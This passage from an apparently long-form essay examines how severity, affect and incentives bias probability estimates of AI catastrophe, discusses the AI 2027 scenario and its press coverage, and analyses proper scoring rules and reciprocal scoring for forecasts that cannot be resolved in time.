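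In the first experiment, everyone saw the same three grids of 2,236 colored cells, with each cell standing for an apple tree. Under 5% of the trees were yellow in one grid, 50% in another and over 90% in the third. People estimated the chance that a farmer's daughter, picking at random, would take an apple from a yellow tree. Some read that the yellow trees bore fatally poisonous fruit, and others read that the fruit was only sour.

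Among the 73 people left after exclusions, the poison group gave higher estimates on all three grids. The test statistics imply an average gap of about 5 percentage points. In two repeats, with 100 and 227 people, the gaps were about 3 points.

The effect disappeared when Harris replaced the orchard scenario with one about a bomber that was running out of fuel and had to drop its bomb. In two experiments, one with 61 people and another with 110, participants judged the chance that the bomb would hit land instead of a river. Their estimates were about the same whether the land was a crowded city or empty fields. This may be because nobody could do anything about the bomb, whereas the farmer might still keep his daughter out of the orchard.

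To test this, Harris and colleagues gave 192 people the poison story. One group read that the farmer had no options left. The other read that he was deciding whether to put up an electric fence and wanted their estimate to help him choose. The second group's estimates were about 3 points higher on average, although the two groups' estimates did not differ on the grid with the most yellow trees.

In a final experiment, 205 people gave probability estimates about debris from air force training flights. Severity raised the estimates when the air force was still choosing a site, but not when it had no alternative site. The standard test found no significant difference between these two results, though a test of the exact predicted pattern was significant. The evidence that control matters is therefore suggestive and comes mostly from the fence experiment.

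### When one error costs more than the other

Weber (1994), in *From Subjective Probabilities to Decision Weights*, had already proposed that such results arise because overestimating a probability is often more or less harmful than underestimating it. A patient who underestimates a "slight chance" of skin cancer may die for lack of treatment, while one who overestimates it loses some time to checkups. With a stomach upset, neither error does much harm. In an earlier study by Weber and Hilton, people who thought they were equally prone to both conditions read "slight chance" as a higher probability for cancer than for a stomach upset. Most people gave the higher probability to stomach upsets because these are more common, which hid the effect of severity.

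Stakes can change price estimates in the same way. In Weber's example, a mechanic values an old Volvo at $2,300 and an uncle values it at $1,800. With 70% of the weight on the mechanic's opinion, the estimate is $2,150. A buyer, who worries about paying too much, might shift 25 percentage points of weight to the lower figure and arrive at $2,025. A seller might shift the same amount to the higher figure and arrive at $2,275. The buyer and seller have the same evidence, and both are supposed to be estimating the car's true value.

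This kind of adjustment can make sense for someone who will act directly on the estimate. Suppose an analyst thinks the probability of loss of control could be anywhere from 0 to 2%, with every value equally likely. If errors in both directions are equally harmful, the best single estimate is 1%. If each percentage point of underestimation does four times as much harm as a percentage point of overestimation, the estimate with the lowest expected harm is 1.6%, because the analyst thinks there is an 80% chance that the true probability is no higher than that.

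A planner who multiplies that 1.6% by the harm counts severity twice. In the running example, the expected harm from loss of control would rise from $10,000 billion to $16,000 billion.

Harris suspects that people don't notice the adjustment, so asking them to be honest may not help. In a bargaining experiment cited in the thesis, buyers and sellers of a used truck privately guessed the other side's price limit. Some still believed their optimistic guesses after the other side revealed its real limit, and decided that their opponents were lying.

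A shift of 3 points hardly matters for a probability of 50%, but it would quadruple a probability of 1%. These experiments can't show whether AI experts shift their estimates that much, since the participants were members of the public judging colored cells. The participants also judged small probabilities poorly in general. When under 5% of the trees were yellow, even the people who read about sour apples put the chance at 13% on average, an error larger than the severity effect.

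Weber's account also predicts that the effect will reverse when overestimating has worse consequences than underestimating. If a high risk estimate would force an AI company to delay a product, its staff might tend to underestimate a risk that a regulator would tend to overestimate.

### Liking a technology makes it seem safer

People can see less risk in a technology when they see benefits in it. Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000), in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, proposed that people judge both risk and benefit from their overall good or bad feeling about a technology, a shortcut they called the affect heuristic. They argued that actual risks and benefits tend to rise together, because people would ban anything that was dangerous and useless.

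In one experiment, 54 Australian students rated the risks and benefits of 23 items, such as pesticides and air travel. Students who saw more benefit in an item tended to see less risk in it. The correlation averaged −0.37 for students who had about five seconds per rating and −0.12 for those with unlimited time, which fits the idea that people rely more on feelings when they can't stop to think. Within each student's own ratings, the correlations were closer, at −0.45 and −0.33, and the difference was only borderline significant.

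To test cause and effect, the second experiment gave 213 students in Oregon short texts about nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives. Each text covered only risks or only benefits. After students read that nuclear power had a good safety record, their average rating of its risk fell from 7.48 to 6.61 on a 10-point scale. Their average rating of its benefit rose from 5.25 to 6.02, although the text had not mentioned benefits. But the texts changed the intended rating in the intended direction only half the time. When they did, the other rating moved as predicted in 45% of cases and the opposite way in 23%.

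Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated the second experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain. Three of the four predictions held:

| What people read | Predicted effect on the other rating | Average change (10-point scale) |
|---|---|---:|
| Benefits are high | Risk falls | −0.62 |
| Benefits are low | Risk rises | −0.14 |
| Risks are high | Benefit falls | −1.01 |
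| Risks are low | Benefit rises | +0.74 |

The replication is strong evidence that the two judgements are linked, but it does not show that feelings cause the link. Efendic and colleagues note that people may take "risky" to mean "bad" and "beneficial" to mean "good." Both teams asked how risky a technology was, which may cover severity as well as probability, so the size of any effect on a stated probability is unknown.

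Because these effects push estimates in opposite directions, no single correction can remove them. Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 1%. A regulator who fears missing a catastrophe says 2%, and an engineer who loves the technology says 0.5%. Halving every estimate would correct the regulator's but lower the engineer's to 0.25%, which is even further from what the evidence supports. The same person may also feel both pressures, since advanced AI could bring large benefits as well as large harms.

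Barron and Yechiam (2009), in *The coexistence of overestimation and underweighting of rare events*, found that people can overestimate the probability of a rare event yet give it too little weight in choices based on experience. Dread can also distort judgments of tractability. According to Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2010), in *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities*, people facing a fearsome risk often neglect its probability and exaggerate how much good precautions would do.

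### AI 2027 and its dates

Purpose can also affect which future people choose to describe, and readers may read the description as a forecast. The best-known case in AI is *AI 2027*, a detailed story that Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025. In it, AI systems take over coding at a leading company in early 2027 and then speed up their own improvement. Within about a year they far surpass the best humans at every cognitive task. The story has two endings, and in the one the authors thought more likely, the AI kills almost everyone in 2030.

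*AI 2027* depicts events moving somewhat faster than its authors expected. Scott Alexander, a co-author, explained at the launch in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2027 to 2028 during the project. They kept 2027 because it was still his most likely year and because "it would be annoying to change." The other authors had later medians. Alexander suggested thinking of the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario," which implies about a one-in-five chance that things would go at least that fast.

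A forecaster's most likely year for an event can be far from their median. Suppose a forecaster gives an event an 8% chance of happening in 2026, 16% in 2027, 14% in 2028 and 12% in 2029, and spreads the other 50% thinly over later decades. Their most likely year is 2027, but their median is the end of 2029, and they give an 84% chance that the event won't happen in 2027.

The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists the medians of Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland for AGI, which it defines as AI that at least matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks:

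| When they gave the forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---:|---:|
| January 2024, at the start of the first draft | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025, at publication | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Lifland, who wrote the first draft, therefore began work on the story while expecting AGI about a decade later than the story did.

Several newspapers missed the distinction. When the AI Futures Project published a new model with later dates, The Guardian reported that a leading expert had delayed the timeline for AI's "possible destruction of humanity." Inc. told its readers that he had predicted the end of humanity in 2027, although the story places it in 2030. The project replied that it had never been confident in 2027, and that reporters had compared the year it previously considered most likely with medians or with the new model's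 output. Kokotajlo's median had moved by about two and a half years, but the delay seems a year longer when measured from 2027.

The project admitted that it had not displayed its medians very prominently, and it added a paragraph about its uncertainty to the story's foreword. It also wrote to the publications. One author reported in the comments on *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that only one publication had answered, and that it denied making any mistake.

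The dates have since moved slightly earlier again. The project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimates that AI has progressed at 70 to 90% of the speed in the story. At 75%, a leading AI company would reach the point in mid-2027 where it would rather lose its human programmers than its AI coding tools.

The update also changed what the forecasts mean. They now assume that AI develops as fast as technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow it down, because the forecasters consider that "more informative." One forecaster gives the coding milestone a 60% chance by January 2030. A reader who thinks there is a one in four chance that governments will delay it past that date should lower this to 45%. Earlier forecasts were ambiguous because the project's documents implied that they allowed for such delays, while some forecasters assumed there would be none.

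### What a scenario is for

Scenario planners write stories about the future to test their plans, and often judge a story by what it teaches. Lifland defended *AI 2027* along these lines in AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview. The team wanted the story to be as plausible as possible for its level of detail. Readers can point to the step they disagree with more easily in a concrete story than in a vague warning that AI might take over. Lifland thought it worth committing to details even when each was improbable. He put the chance that the story was right about the AI's eventual goals, for example, at perhaps 10 or 20%.

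Choosing the most likely event at every step would not have made the story more realistic, because a typical future includes some events that were individually unlikely. In Lifland's example, some wild event has a 3% chance of happening each month. The chance of at least one over three years is 67%, but a writer who always picks the likelier option will never include one.

The writers also learned something that did not depend on the story's dates when they tried to write a good ending in which humanity slows down for long enough to make AI safe, even if that takes much more than a few months. Every version needed political events they found hard to believe, so they settled for a happy ending that relies partly on luck. The story's detailed timeline now also makes it possible to measure how far reality has fallen behind it.

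The main objection is that readers will attach a probability to a story whether or not it includes one, and that detail makes them attach too high a number. *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks* (Yudkowsky, 2006) describes an experiment from a forecasting conference. One group of professional analysts estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. A second group estimated the probability of both that break and a Russian invasion of Poland, and gave significantly higher numbers, although two events together can't be more likely than one of them alone. A story with ten details, each 80% likely if the earlier ones come true, has only an 11% chance of being entirely right, but more people may believe it than a one-line summary.

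Detail can also lead people to pay more for narrower protection. Yudkowsky describes business students due to travel to Bangkok who said what they would pay for terrorism insurance. On average, they offered $17.19 for cover on the flight home, $13.90 for both flights and $7.44 for the entire trip, including the flights. Someone who takes *AI 2027* literally might likewise pay more to stop Chinese spies from stealing an American company's AI, as they do in the story, than to stop all theft of it.

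The experiment's analysts were asked for probabilities, so their answers don't prove that people who read a story for pleasure or instruction do the same. The coverage of *AI 2027* is more direct evidence, though it shows how a few newspapers read the story, not what most readers believed. It suggests that caveats in the text do little to prevent misreading when the title contains a year.

Authors can keep the detail in a scenario and state next to the title how likely they think it is that events will move that fast. A planner who wants to rank the story's main danger should put a probability on a broader event, such as "AI systems that have automated AI research seize control before 2035." That event covers futures without Chinese spies or a bioweapon, and futures in which everything happens four years later.

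## Scoring rules that reward honest probabilities

People who grade forecasters may also punish one kind of error more than the other. An analyst who could lose their job for missing a disaster, but not for a false alarm, has a reason to report high probabilities. A scoring rule replaces this kind of judgement with a formula that calculates a penalty from the stated probability and the actual outcome, so a lower score is better. The rule is proper if forecasters get the lowest expected penalty by stating the probability they believe, and strictly proper if every other report gives a higher one.

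*Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) traces the Brier score to a 1950 paper on weather forecasts and the logarithmic score to 1952 or earlier. It treats scores as rewards to maximize, but *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) notes that most newer work treats them as penalties.

### Two proper scores

Suppose a forecaster believes that a scenario has probability p and reports q. The two scores are:

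- **Brier score:** (1 − q)² if the scenario happens, and q² if it doesn't
- **Logarithmic (log) score:** −ln q if the scenario happens, and −ln(1 − q) if it doesn't

If a forecaster reports a probability of 20%, the Brier penalty is 0.64 if the scenario happens and 0.04 if it doesn't. The corresponding log penalties are 1.61 and 0.22.

To show that the Brier score is proper, multiply each penalty by its probability and add:

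**p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)**

The last term doesn't depend on the report, and (q − p)² is zero only if q equals p, so the honest report is better than any other.

The expected log penalty is −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q). Its slope as q changes is (q − p) / (q(1 − q)), which is negative when q is below p and positive when q is above it. The expected penalty is therefore lowest at q = p.

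Some natural-looking rules fail this test. If the penalty were the distance between the report and the outcome, someone who believed p and reported q would expect a penalty of p + q(1 − 2p). This shrinks as q falls whenever p is under 50%, so someone who believed 1% would do best by reporting zero. *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility* (Levinstein, 2017) gives the example of an urn with one red, one green and one blue ball. A person who gives each color a probability of zero gets a total penalty of 1 whichever ball is drawn, while a person who gives each color one third gets 4/3. On a list of rare catastrophes, this rule would favor reporting zero for every scenario.

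Propriety also assumes that forecasters want the best average score. A contestant who cares only about finishing first may do better by gambling on extreme reports. *Tailored proper scoring rules elicit decision weights* points out that someone who gives a 1% chance the weight of a 5% chance when making decisions will tend to report 5%, even if the rule is adjusted for how they value money.

### Weights set before and after the outcome

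The organizer can safely include severity in a score by fixing a weight for each question in advance. Suppose a question about loss of control counts 50 times as much as one about hiring software. Its penalty is then 50 times as large whether or not the event happens, so the same report still minimizes the expected penalty. As *Locally tail-scale invariant scoring rules for evaluation of extreme value forecasts* (2023) notes, a weighted sum of proper scores is proper. The weights affect which forecasters rank highest and where they spend their research time, but don't change the probabilities they should report.

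A weight that depends on the outcome does change it. An organizer might multiply the penalty by w1 if the scenario happens and by w0 if it doesn't, because missing a catastrophe seems worse than raising a false alarm. The expected Brier penalty is then:

**p·w1·(1 − q)² + (1 − p)·w0·q²**

Setting the slope to zero gives p·w1·(1 − q) = (1 − p)·w0·q, so the best report is:

**q = p·w1 / (p·w1 + (1 − p)·w0)**

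The log score and every other strictly proper rule give the same answer, because dividing the weighted penalty by p·w1 + (1 − p)·w0 leaves the ordinary expected penalty of someone whose true belief is this new q.

If a forecaster gives loss of control a probability of 1%, as in the running example, and w1 is 50 and w0 is 1, their best report is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.99), or 34%. A planner who treated the 34% as a probability would count severity twice and calculate an expected harm of about $336,000 billion instead of $10,000 billion.

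A reader who knows the weights can undo the distortion. The weights multiply the odds by w1/w0, so if that ratio is 50, dividing reported odds of 50 to 99 by 50 gives the original 1 to 99. But this works only if every forecaster has fully adjusted their report, and some will have reported their true probabilities.

Skill scores can implicitly apply a weight of this kind. They compare a forecaster's penalty with that of a reference forecast, such as the historical frequency, and Gneiting and Raftery warn that such scores are generally improper. Suppose the reference forecast for a single question is 1%. Its Brier penalty is 0.98 if the event happens and 0.0001 if it doesn't. Dividing the forecaster's penalty by the reference's has the same effect as setting w1 to about 1 and w0 to 10,000, so a forecaster who also believes 1% should report about 0.0001%. The problem shrinks with many independent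 questions, because each outcome has little effect on the reference's average penalty.

### The forecaster's dilemma

People often grade forecasters only after something terrible has happened. This amounts to setting w0 to zero, so anyone who thinks the event is possible at all gets the best expected score by reporting 100%. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) describes how this makes honest forecasters look worse than people who always predict calamity.

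After an earthquake killed 309 people in the Italian city of L'Aquila in 2009, a court sentenced six scientists and an official to six years in prison over their failure to warn the public. Higher courts later cleared the scientists and cut the official's sentence to two years. An honest seismologist would still have learned from the trial that stating a low probability can be dangerous.

Lerch and colleagues showed the effect in a simulation of 10,000 outcomes. Part of each outcome was knowable in advance, and a larger part was pure chance. One forecaster made perfect use of the knowable part. Another ignored it and always gave the long-run distribution. An "extremist" had the same information as the perfect forecaster but added 2.5 to every forecast, although only about one outcome in forty exceeded 2. The table gives their average penalties:

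| Forecaster | Log score, all outcomes | Log score, highest 5% only | Proper score weighted toward the top |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Perfect | 1.22 | 2.30 | 0.164 |
| Long-run distribution | 1.42 | 3.03 | 0.204 |
| Extremist | 5.90 | 1.88 | 2.205 |

The extremist is by far the worst forecaster overall but wins if the evaluator looks only at the extreme outcomes. The score in the last column avoids this by also counting outcomes below the cutoff. It uses exact values only for outcomes above the cutoff, but when an outcome falls below, it still penalizes a forecaster who gave too much probability to values above.

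This reversal depends on how predictable the events are. When enough of the outcome was predictable, the perfect forecaster won even among the extreme outcomes. Unprecedented AI disasters are probably less predictable, which makes it hard to distinguish skill from luck or from always predicting disaster.

Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang found signs of the same problem among professionals. In *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, they argue that correctly predicting an extreme event can be evidence of poor judgement. They used a formal model, two laboratory experiments and economic forecasts from the Wall Street Journal. According to Warwick Business School's *those experts heralded for beating the odds were just lucky*, the data included three years of quarterly forecasts of inflation and interest rates, and the experts who had big successes by going against the consensus had the worst long-term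 records.

Evaluators can judge alarms fairly by grouping forecasts by their stated probability instead of by outcome. If someone has said "30%" a hundred times, about thirty of those events should have happened. Someone who warned of an AI disaster that then occurred deserves credit only after a check of their other warnings. For human extinction, the bias favors low forecasts instead, because nobody would be left to grade the forecasts if it happened. That sets w1 to zero, so a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting 0%.

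### Tenfold errors about rare events

Proper scoring rules all give honest reports the lowest expected penalty, but they can differ greatly in how much they penalize an error. Under the Brier score, reporting q instead of p adds (q − p)² to the expected penalty. Under the log score, it adds p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)), the Kullback-Leibler divergence.

| True probability | Report | Added Brier penalty | Added log penalty |
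|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.000081 | 0.014 |
| 1% | 10% | 0.0081 | 0.071 |
| 50% | 60% | 0.01 | 0.020 |
| 1% | 0% | 0.0001 | infinite |

Calling a 50% chance 60% adds over 120 times as much to the expected penalty as calling a 1% chance 0.1% under the Brier score, but only about 1.5 times as much under the log score. Both rules penalize a tenfold overestimate of a 1% chance more than a tenfold underestimate, by a factor of 100 for Brier and about 5 for log. A forecaster who habitually understates rare catastrophes can therefore keep an excellent average Brier score.

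These priorities can be the reverse of what a planner needs. In the running example, lowering the probability of loss of control from 1% to 0.1% would cut the benefit of spending the budget there from $50 billion to $5 billion, moving it from first place to a tie for second with the grid attack. Putting AI fraud at 80% instead of 90% would not change the ranking. Yet the fraud error adds 0.01 to the Brier penalty and 0.037 to the log penalty, more than the loss-of-control error adds under either rule.

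Fixed question weights can correct this. If each question's weight is proportional to the harm at stake, loss of control counts 20,000 times as much as fraud, and the Brier penalty for the error about loss of control is about 160 times the penalty for the error about fraud. But one yes-or-no outcome then decides almost the whole contest.

Any scoring rule requires many outcomes to compare forecasters reliably. Suppose 100 independent events each have a 1% chance of happening, and one person forecasts 1% for each while another forecasts 0.1%. There is a 37% chance that none of the events happens, in which case the person who said 0.1% gets the better score under any strictly proper rule.

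### The decisions behind a score

The statistician Mark Schervish showed in 1989 that a proper score adds up the losses from many possible decisions. *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009) traces the idea to work from 1966.

Suppose a planner is deciding whether to spend $10 billion on emergency preparations that would reduce the harm from a loss of control by 0.5%, or $5,000 billion, without making it less likely. The preparations are worth buying if the probability of a loss of control is above 10/5,000, or 0.2%. If the true probability is 1%, they save $50 billion on average. A planner who relies on a report of 0.1% will skip them and lose a net $40 billion on average. Reports of 0.3% and 30% both lead to the right choice, although the first is too low and the second is far too high.

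Levinstein turns such a decision into a scoring rule. If the threshold is t, the rescaled penalty is t for a false alarm and 1 − t for a missed event. The rule is proper but not strictly proper, because all reports on the same side of the threshold get the same penalty.

Forecasters rarely know which decisions will depend on their numbers. They can average over every threshold, giving each a weight m(t) that reflects how likely such a decision is and how much is at stake in it. The penalties are then:

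- **If the scenario happens:** the integral of (1 − t)·m(t) from q to 1
- **If it doesn't:** the integral of t·m(t) from 0 to q

Schervish proved that, apart from technical exceptions, every proper rule has this form. If m(t) is 2 everywhere, the integrals are (1 − q)² and q², which give the Brier score. If m(t) is 1/(t(1 − t)), they are −ln q and −ln(1 − q), which give the log score.

This explains the errors in the table. Reporting 0.1% instead of 1% misleads only planners whose thresholds lie between the two. That range covers less than a hundredth of all thresholds, so the error has little effect on a score that weights every threshold equally. The log score, by contrast, gives a threshold of 0.5% about 50 times the weight of one at 50%.

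Choosing a scoring rule therefore means taking a position on which decisions matter. The most common measure, the share of yes-or-no calls that turn out right, puts all its weight on a threshold of 50%, so it can't distinguish a forecast of 0.1% from one of 40%. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) makes a similar point about formulas that combine two probabilities into one. Different formulas can give very different results and still lead to the same decision at 50%, so accuracy at that threshold doesn't show the difference.

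Levinstein thinks the right weights depend on the topic. For rain, most decisions depend on whether the probability is above or below roughly a half. For a house fire, 1% and 0.01% justify different amounts of insurance, but one in a million and one in ten million are practically the same. For an AI catastrophe, how far the weight should extend toward zero depends on the cost of the cheapest useful precaution. If the preparations above cost $10 million instead of $10 billion, their threshold would be 0.0002%, and very small probabilities would start to matter.

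An evaluator can legitimately use stakes to help choose m(t) before seeing any outcome, and the forecaster's best report is still their true probability.

### Whether the choice of rule matters in practice

Researchers have often said that the choice of scoring rule hardly matters, since the popular rules tend to rank forecasters alike. Merkle and Steyvers, in *Choosing a strictly proper scoring rule*, checked this with public forecasts of world events, such as changes of government. Among ten people who had answered the same 21 questions, the rankings by Brier score and log score had a correlation of only 0.15. One person came third by Brier score and last by log score because some of their extreme forecasts were wrong.

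Merkle and Steyvers also compared 624 individuals with the crowd's average forecast. Under the Brier score, the average beat 519 of them (83%). Under a proper rule that stressed low probabilities, it beat only 333 (53%). The average was good at predicting that nothing would change but poor at predicting change. An organization deciding whether to trust a crowd's average about upheavals could therefore decide either way, depending on which rule it used.

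One way to avoid choosing is to plot a forecaster's average loss at every threshold, which is called a Murphy curve. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023) recommend this in *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers*. If one forecaster's curve is below another's throughout, that forecaster is better under every proper rule. If the curves cross, a planner can compare them at the thresholds for their own decisions. In the running example, with a $10 billion budget, these thresholds are 0.2% for loss of control, 1% for the pandemic and 40% for the grid attack. The area under the curve is the Brier score, so a planner who sees only that number learns almost nothing about how the forecasters compare at the first two thresholds.

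### The log score's infinite penalty

A serious drawback of the log score is that a forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens gets an infinite penalty, and their average stays infinite however well they do later. Dimitriadis and colleagues give a real example from solar flare forecasting, where a Korean forecast had a slightly better Brier score than one from Trinity College Dublin (0.184 against 0.193) but an infinite log score, while the Dublin forecast's log score was 0.587.

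The economist Reinhard Selten objected in 1998 that the log score treats wrongly calling an improbable event impossible as "an unforgivable sin." He also thought it unacceptable to take small differences between small probabilities so seriously. His second complaint is weak for rare catastrophes, because the difference between 0.1% and 1% determined whether the $10 billion was worth spending. His first complaint is stronger, because the log score gives an infinite penalty to a forecast of 0% when the event happens, while a planner who trusts that forecast may lose a great deal but only a finite amount.

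Capping the log score's penalty makes the score improper. Suppose the organizer caps it at 6.91, the penalty for a forecast of 0.1% when the event happens. A forecaster who believes the probability is 0.2% expects a penalty of 0.0144 for reporting it honestly and 0.0138 for reporting zero. Anyone who believes the probability is below about 0.27% does best by reporting zero, so the forecasts lose the differences between small probabilities that the log score was supposed to preserve.

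Rounding extreme forecasts, unlike capping the penalty, keeps penalties finite without giving anyone a reason to lie. The organizer treats every report below 0.1% as 0.1% and every report above 99.9% as 99.9%. In Schervish's terms, thresholds beyond those limits get no weight. The organizer should set the lower limit below the smallest probability that would change a decision.

### Rules tailored to a decision

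An evaluator who knows roughly which decisions matter can design a scoring rule for them. A common choice is the beta family, which gives each decision threshold t the weight m(t) = t^(α−1) × (1 − t)^(β−1). Setting α and β to 1 gives the Brier score up to a constant factor, and setting both to 0 gives the log score. When both are positive, α/(α + β) is roughly the harm of a false alarm divided by the combined harm of a false alarm and a miss, so an α that is small relative to β puts more weight on low thresholds.

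Merkle and Steyvers suggest fixing that share first. The remaining choice made little difference to their rankings when the share was between 0.2 and 0.8. The rankings varied much more outside that range, which is where catastrophes fall, since the matching share for the $10 billion of preparations is 0.002. An evaluator of catastrophe forecasts should therefore try several rules. Some will be strictly proper only in theory, such as one in the family that gives practically the same penalty to a forecaster who always says 50% and one who always says 85%.

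The weighting is easy to reverse by mistake. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) applies the family to AI agents that estimate their own chance of finishing a task. It recommends a small α relative to β to penalize overconfidence in success, and tests a rule with α = 2 and β = 4. But by Schervish's formulas, an agent that claims certain success and fails gets a penalty of 1/60 under that rule, while one that claims certain failure and succeeds gets 1/30. Swapping the two parameters would put the heavier penalty on overconfidence.

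Johnstone, Jose and Winkler (2011), in *Tailored scoring rules for probabilities*, go further by deriving the rule from one decision-maker's options and preferences. The expert then earns more for the kind of precision that helps that decision-maker. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) uses Schervish's result to evaluate medical predictions according to how serious different errors are. Rules also differ in how strongly they reward extra research, and *Binary Scoring Rules that Incentivize Precision* (2020) finds a single best rule by that standard. Tailoring requires someone to say what the forecasts are for, which is harder when a company, a regulator and a charity will all use the same number.

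### Scoring forecasts of how bad it will be

Severity is uncertain too, so a forecaster may give a probability distribution over the amount of harm. An evaluator can break this into yes-or-no questions, such as whether the harm will exceed $10 billion, $100 billion or $1,000 billion, and apply the Brier score to each. Doing so at every cutoff and adding the results gives the continuous ranked probability score. The threshold-weighted version, which *Weighted scoringRules* (2023) describes, gives some cutoffs more weight than others. These cutoffs are amounts of harm, unlike Schervish's thresholds, which are probabilities. The weighted score is proper for the same reason as a contest with fixed question weights. In the simulation by Lerch and colleagues, it again ranked the extremist last.

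A second family is confusingly called "outcome-weighted" scores. These do depend on the outcome, but they first rescale the forecast to cover only the region of interest. They evaluate the forecast of how bad a disaster would be if one happened, which an evaluator can fairly judge on disasters alone. They don't evaluate the forecast of how likely a disaster was. An evaluator can add an ordinary score for that probability, applied whether or not a disaster happens, which keeps probability and severity separate.

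Giving extreme outcomes more weight in a score doesn't add evidence about them. In the simulations in *Evaluating forecasts for high-impact events using transformed kernel scores* (2022), outcome-weighted scores lost nearly all their ability to identify the better forecast as fewer outcomes passed the cutoff, while threshold-weighted scores lost less of it. Lerch and colleagues found that the unweighted log score often identified the better forecast at least as reliably as the weighted scores, because it also used the information in ordinary outcomes.

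Brehmer and Strokorb prove in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties* (2019) that no proper score can reliably separate forecasts that differ only in how they treat increasingly extreme outcomes. Two forecasts can have almost the same expected score and completely different tails. For example, leaving out a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $1,000,000 billion catastrophe removes $1,000 billion of expected harm but adds only 0.000001 to the expected Brier penalty on that question.

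*Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024) therefore proposes checking separately whether extreme outcomes are as frequent and as large as the forecasts imply. *Scoring Rules with Normalized Upper Order Statistics for Tail Inference* (2026) argues that weighting everything above a fixed cutoff doesn't solve the problem, and bases its score on the largest observations instead. Both methods suit floods and storms, which have long records of extremes.

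## Forecasting AI catastrophes that cannot be checked in time

AI catastrophes have no historical record like the one for floods and storms, and the worst would leave nobody alive to start one. One question in Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), a series on a public forecasting site, is whether AI will reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people before 2100. The series ends on July 1, 2100, and anyone who correctly forecasts extinction will almost certainly not be alive to get credit for it.

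### Why ordinary scoring fails

Extinction would leave nobody to penalize a forecast of 0%. The long wait also weakens the incentive for honesty, even among people who expect to survive. Suppose a tournament pays $1,000 minus $1,000 times the Brier penalty. A forecaster who believes the probability is 1% gains about 8 cents on average by reporting 1% instead of 0.1%. If the tournament pays out in 2100, those 8 cents are worth about a fifth of a cent today at 5% interest.

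A warning can also look wrong because someone acted on it. Say a new AI system has a 40% chance of causing a disaster if the company releases it as planned, and a 2% chance if the company adds expensive safeguards. An analyst warns of a 40% chance, the company adds the safeguards, and no disaster occurs. The analyst's Brier penalty is 0.16, while a colleague who said 2% gets 0.0004. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) remark in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that it would be "poor form to celebrate anticipating an avertable train-wreck."

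If the company adds safeguards only when the forecast is at least 10%, then any forecast of 10% or more makes the true probability 2%, and any lower forecast makes it 40%. No single forecast can be right, even if the analyst correctly predicts how the company will respond. The analyst has to give two probabilities, one with the safeguards and one without, and events will test only the one that matches the company's choice.

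### Predicting other forecasters

Reciprocal scoring grades forecasters against each other instead of the outcome. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes a version in which an organizer recruits people with strong forecasting records and splits them into two groups that can't communicate. Each person predicts the median forecast of the other group, and closer predictions win larger prizes. The organizer can pay within days, even for a question about 2100.

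The method assumes that a forecaster's best guide to what other careful people will say is their own careful estimate. Karger and colleagues model someone who gives weight α to being right and weight π to matching the others. For a given amount of research, the best report is:

**Report = (α × own estimate + π × expected forecast of the others) ÷ (α + π)**

If everyone has equally good, unbiased evidence, the forecaster expects the others to reach the same estimate and so reports honestly. But someone who thinks extinction has a 5% chance and expects the other group to say 1% will report 3% if the two weights are equal, and 1% if only the prize matters. Karger and colleagues reply that nobody would expect bias from people with excellent records. This defense is weak for AI risk, because forecasters with excellent records disagree with AI experts and both sides know it.

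Forecasters could also coordinate on a lazy answer. For example, if three people estimate how many deaths pandemics will cause over the next century and win only if their numbers match, all three could write zero. This strategy stops working if they all know that one of them always does the research and all believe that research leads to a single answer. The second condition plainly does not hold for AI extinction.

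Private knowledge is less of a problem in large groups. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that nobody in the group finds it is 0.5%, so a forecaster in the other group who has read it should use it.

Karger and colleagues tested the incentive in June 2021 with 1,284 online participants, who forecast ten quantities, such as oil prices and COVID-19 cases, less than four weeks ahead. Some competed for prizes under Brier scoring and others under reciprocal scoring, while the same prizes were given to a control group by lottery. On a standardized measure of error, where lower is better, the median was −0.53 for the Brier group, −0.52 for the reciprocal group and −0.34 for the control group. On a second measure, which used each person's whole range of estimates, the Brier group did slightly better than the reciprocal group (−0.61 against −0.51).

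So expecting reciprocal scoring made people about as careful as expecting to be scored against a real outcome. But participants in that group were predicting the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, people who had excelled in earlier tournaments, rather than each other's. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) notes that this is closer to scoring against a trusted proxy. A month of oil prices also reveals little about forecasts of extinction, on which two groups can agree and both be wrong.

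### Forecasts that steer a decision

Reciprocal scoring can grade forecasts for actions nobody takes, while scoring against real outcomes can grade only the forecast for the chosen action. This limit affects what experts recommend because, as Chen, Kash and colleagues explain in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, it makes some actions more valuable to the expert than others.

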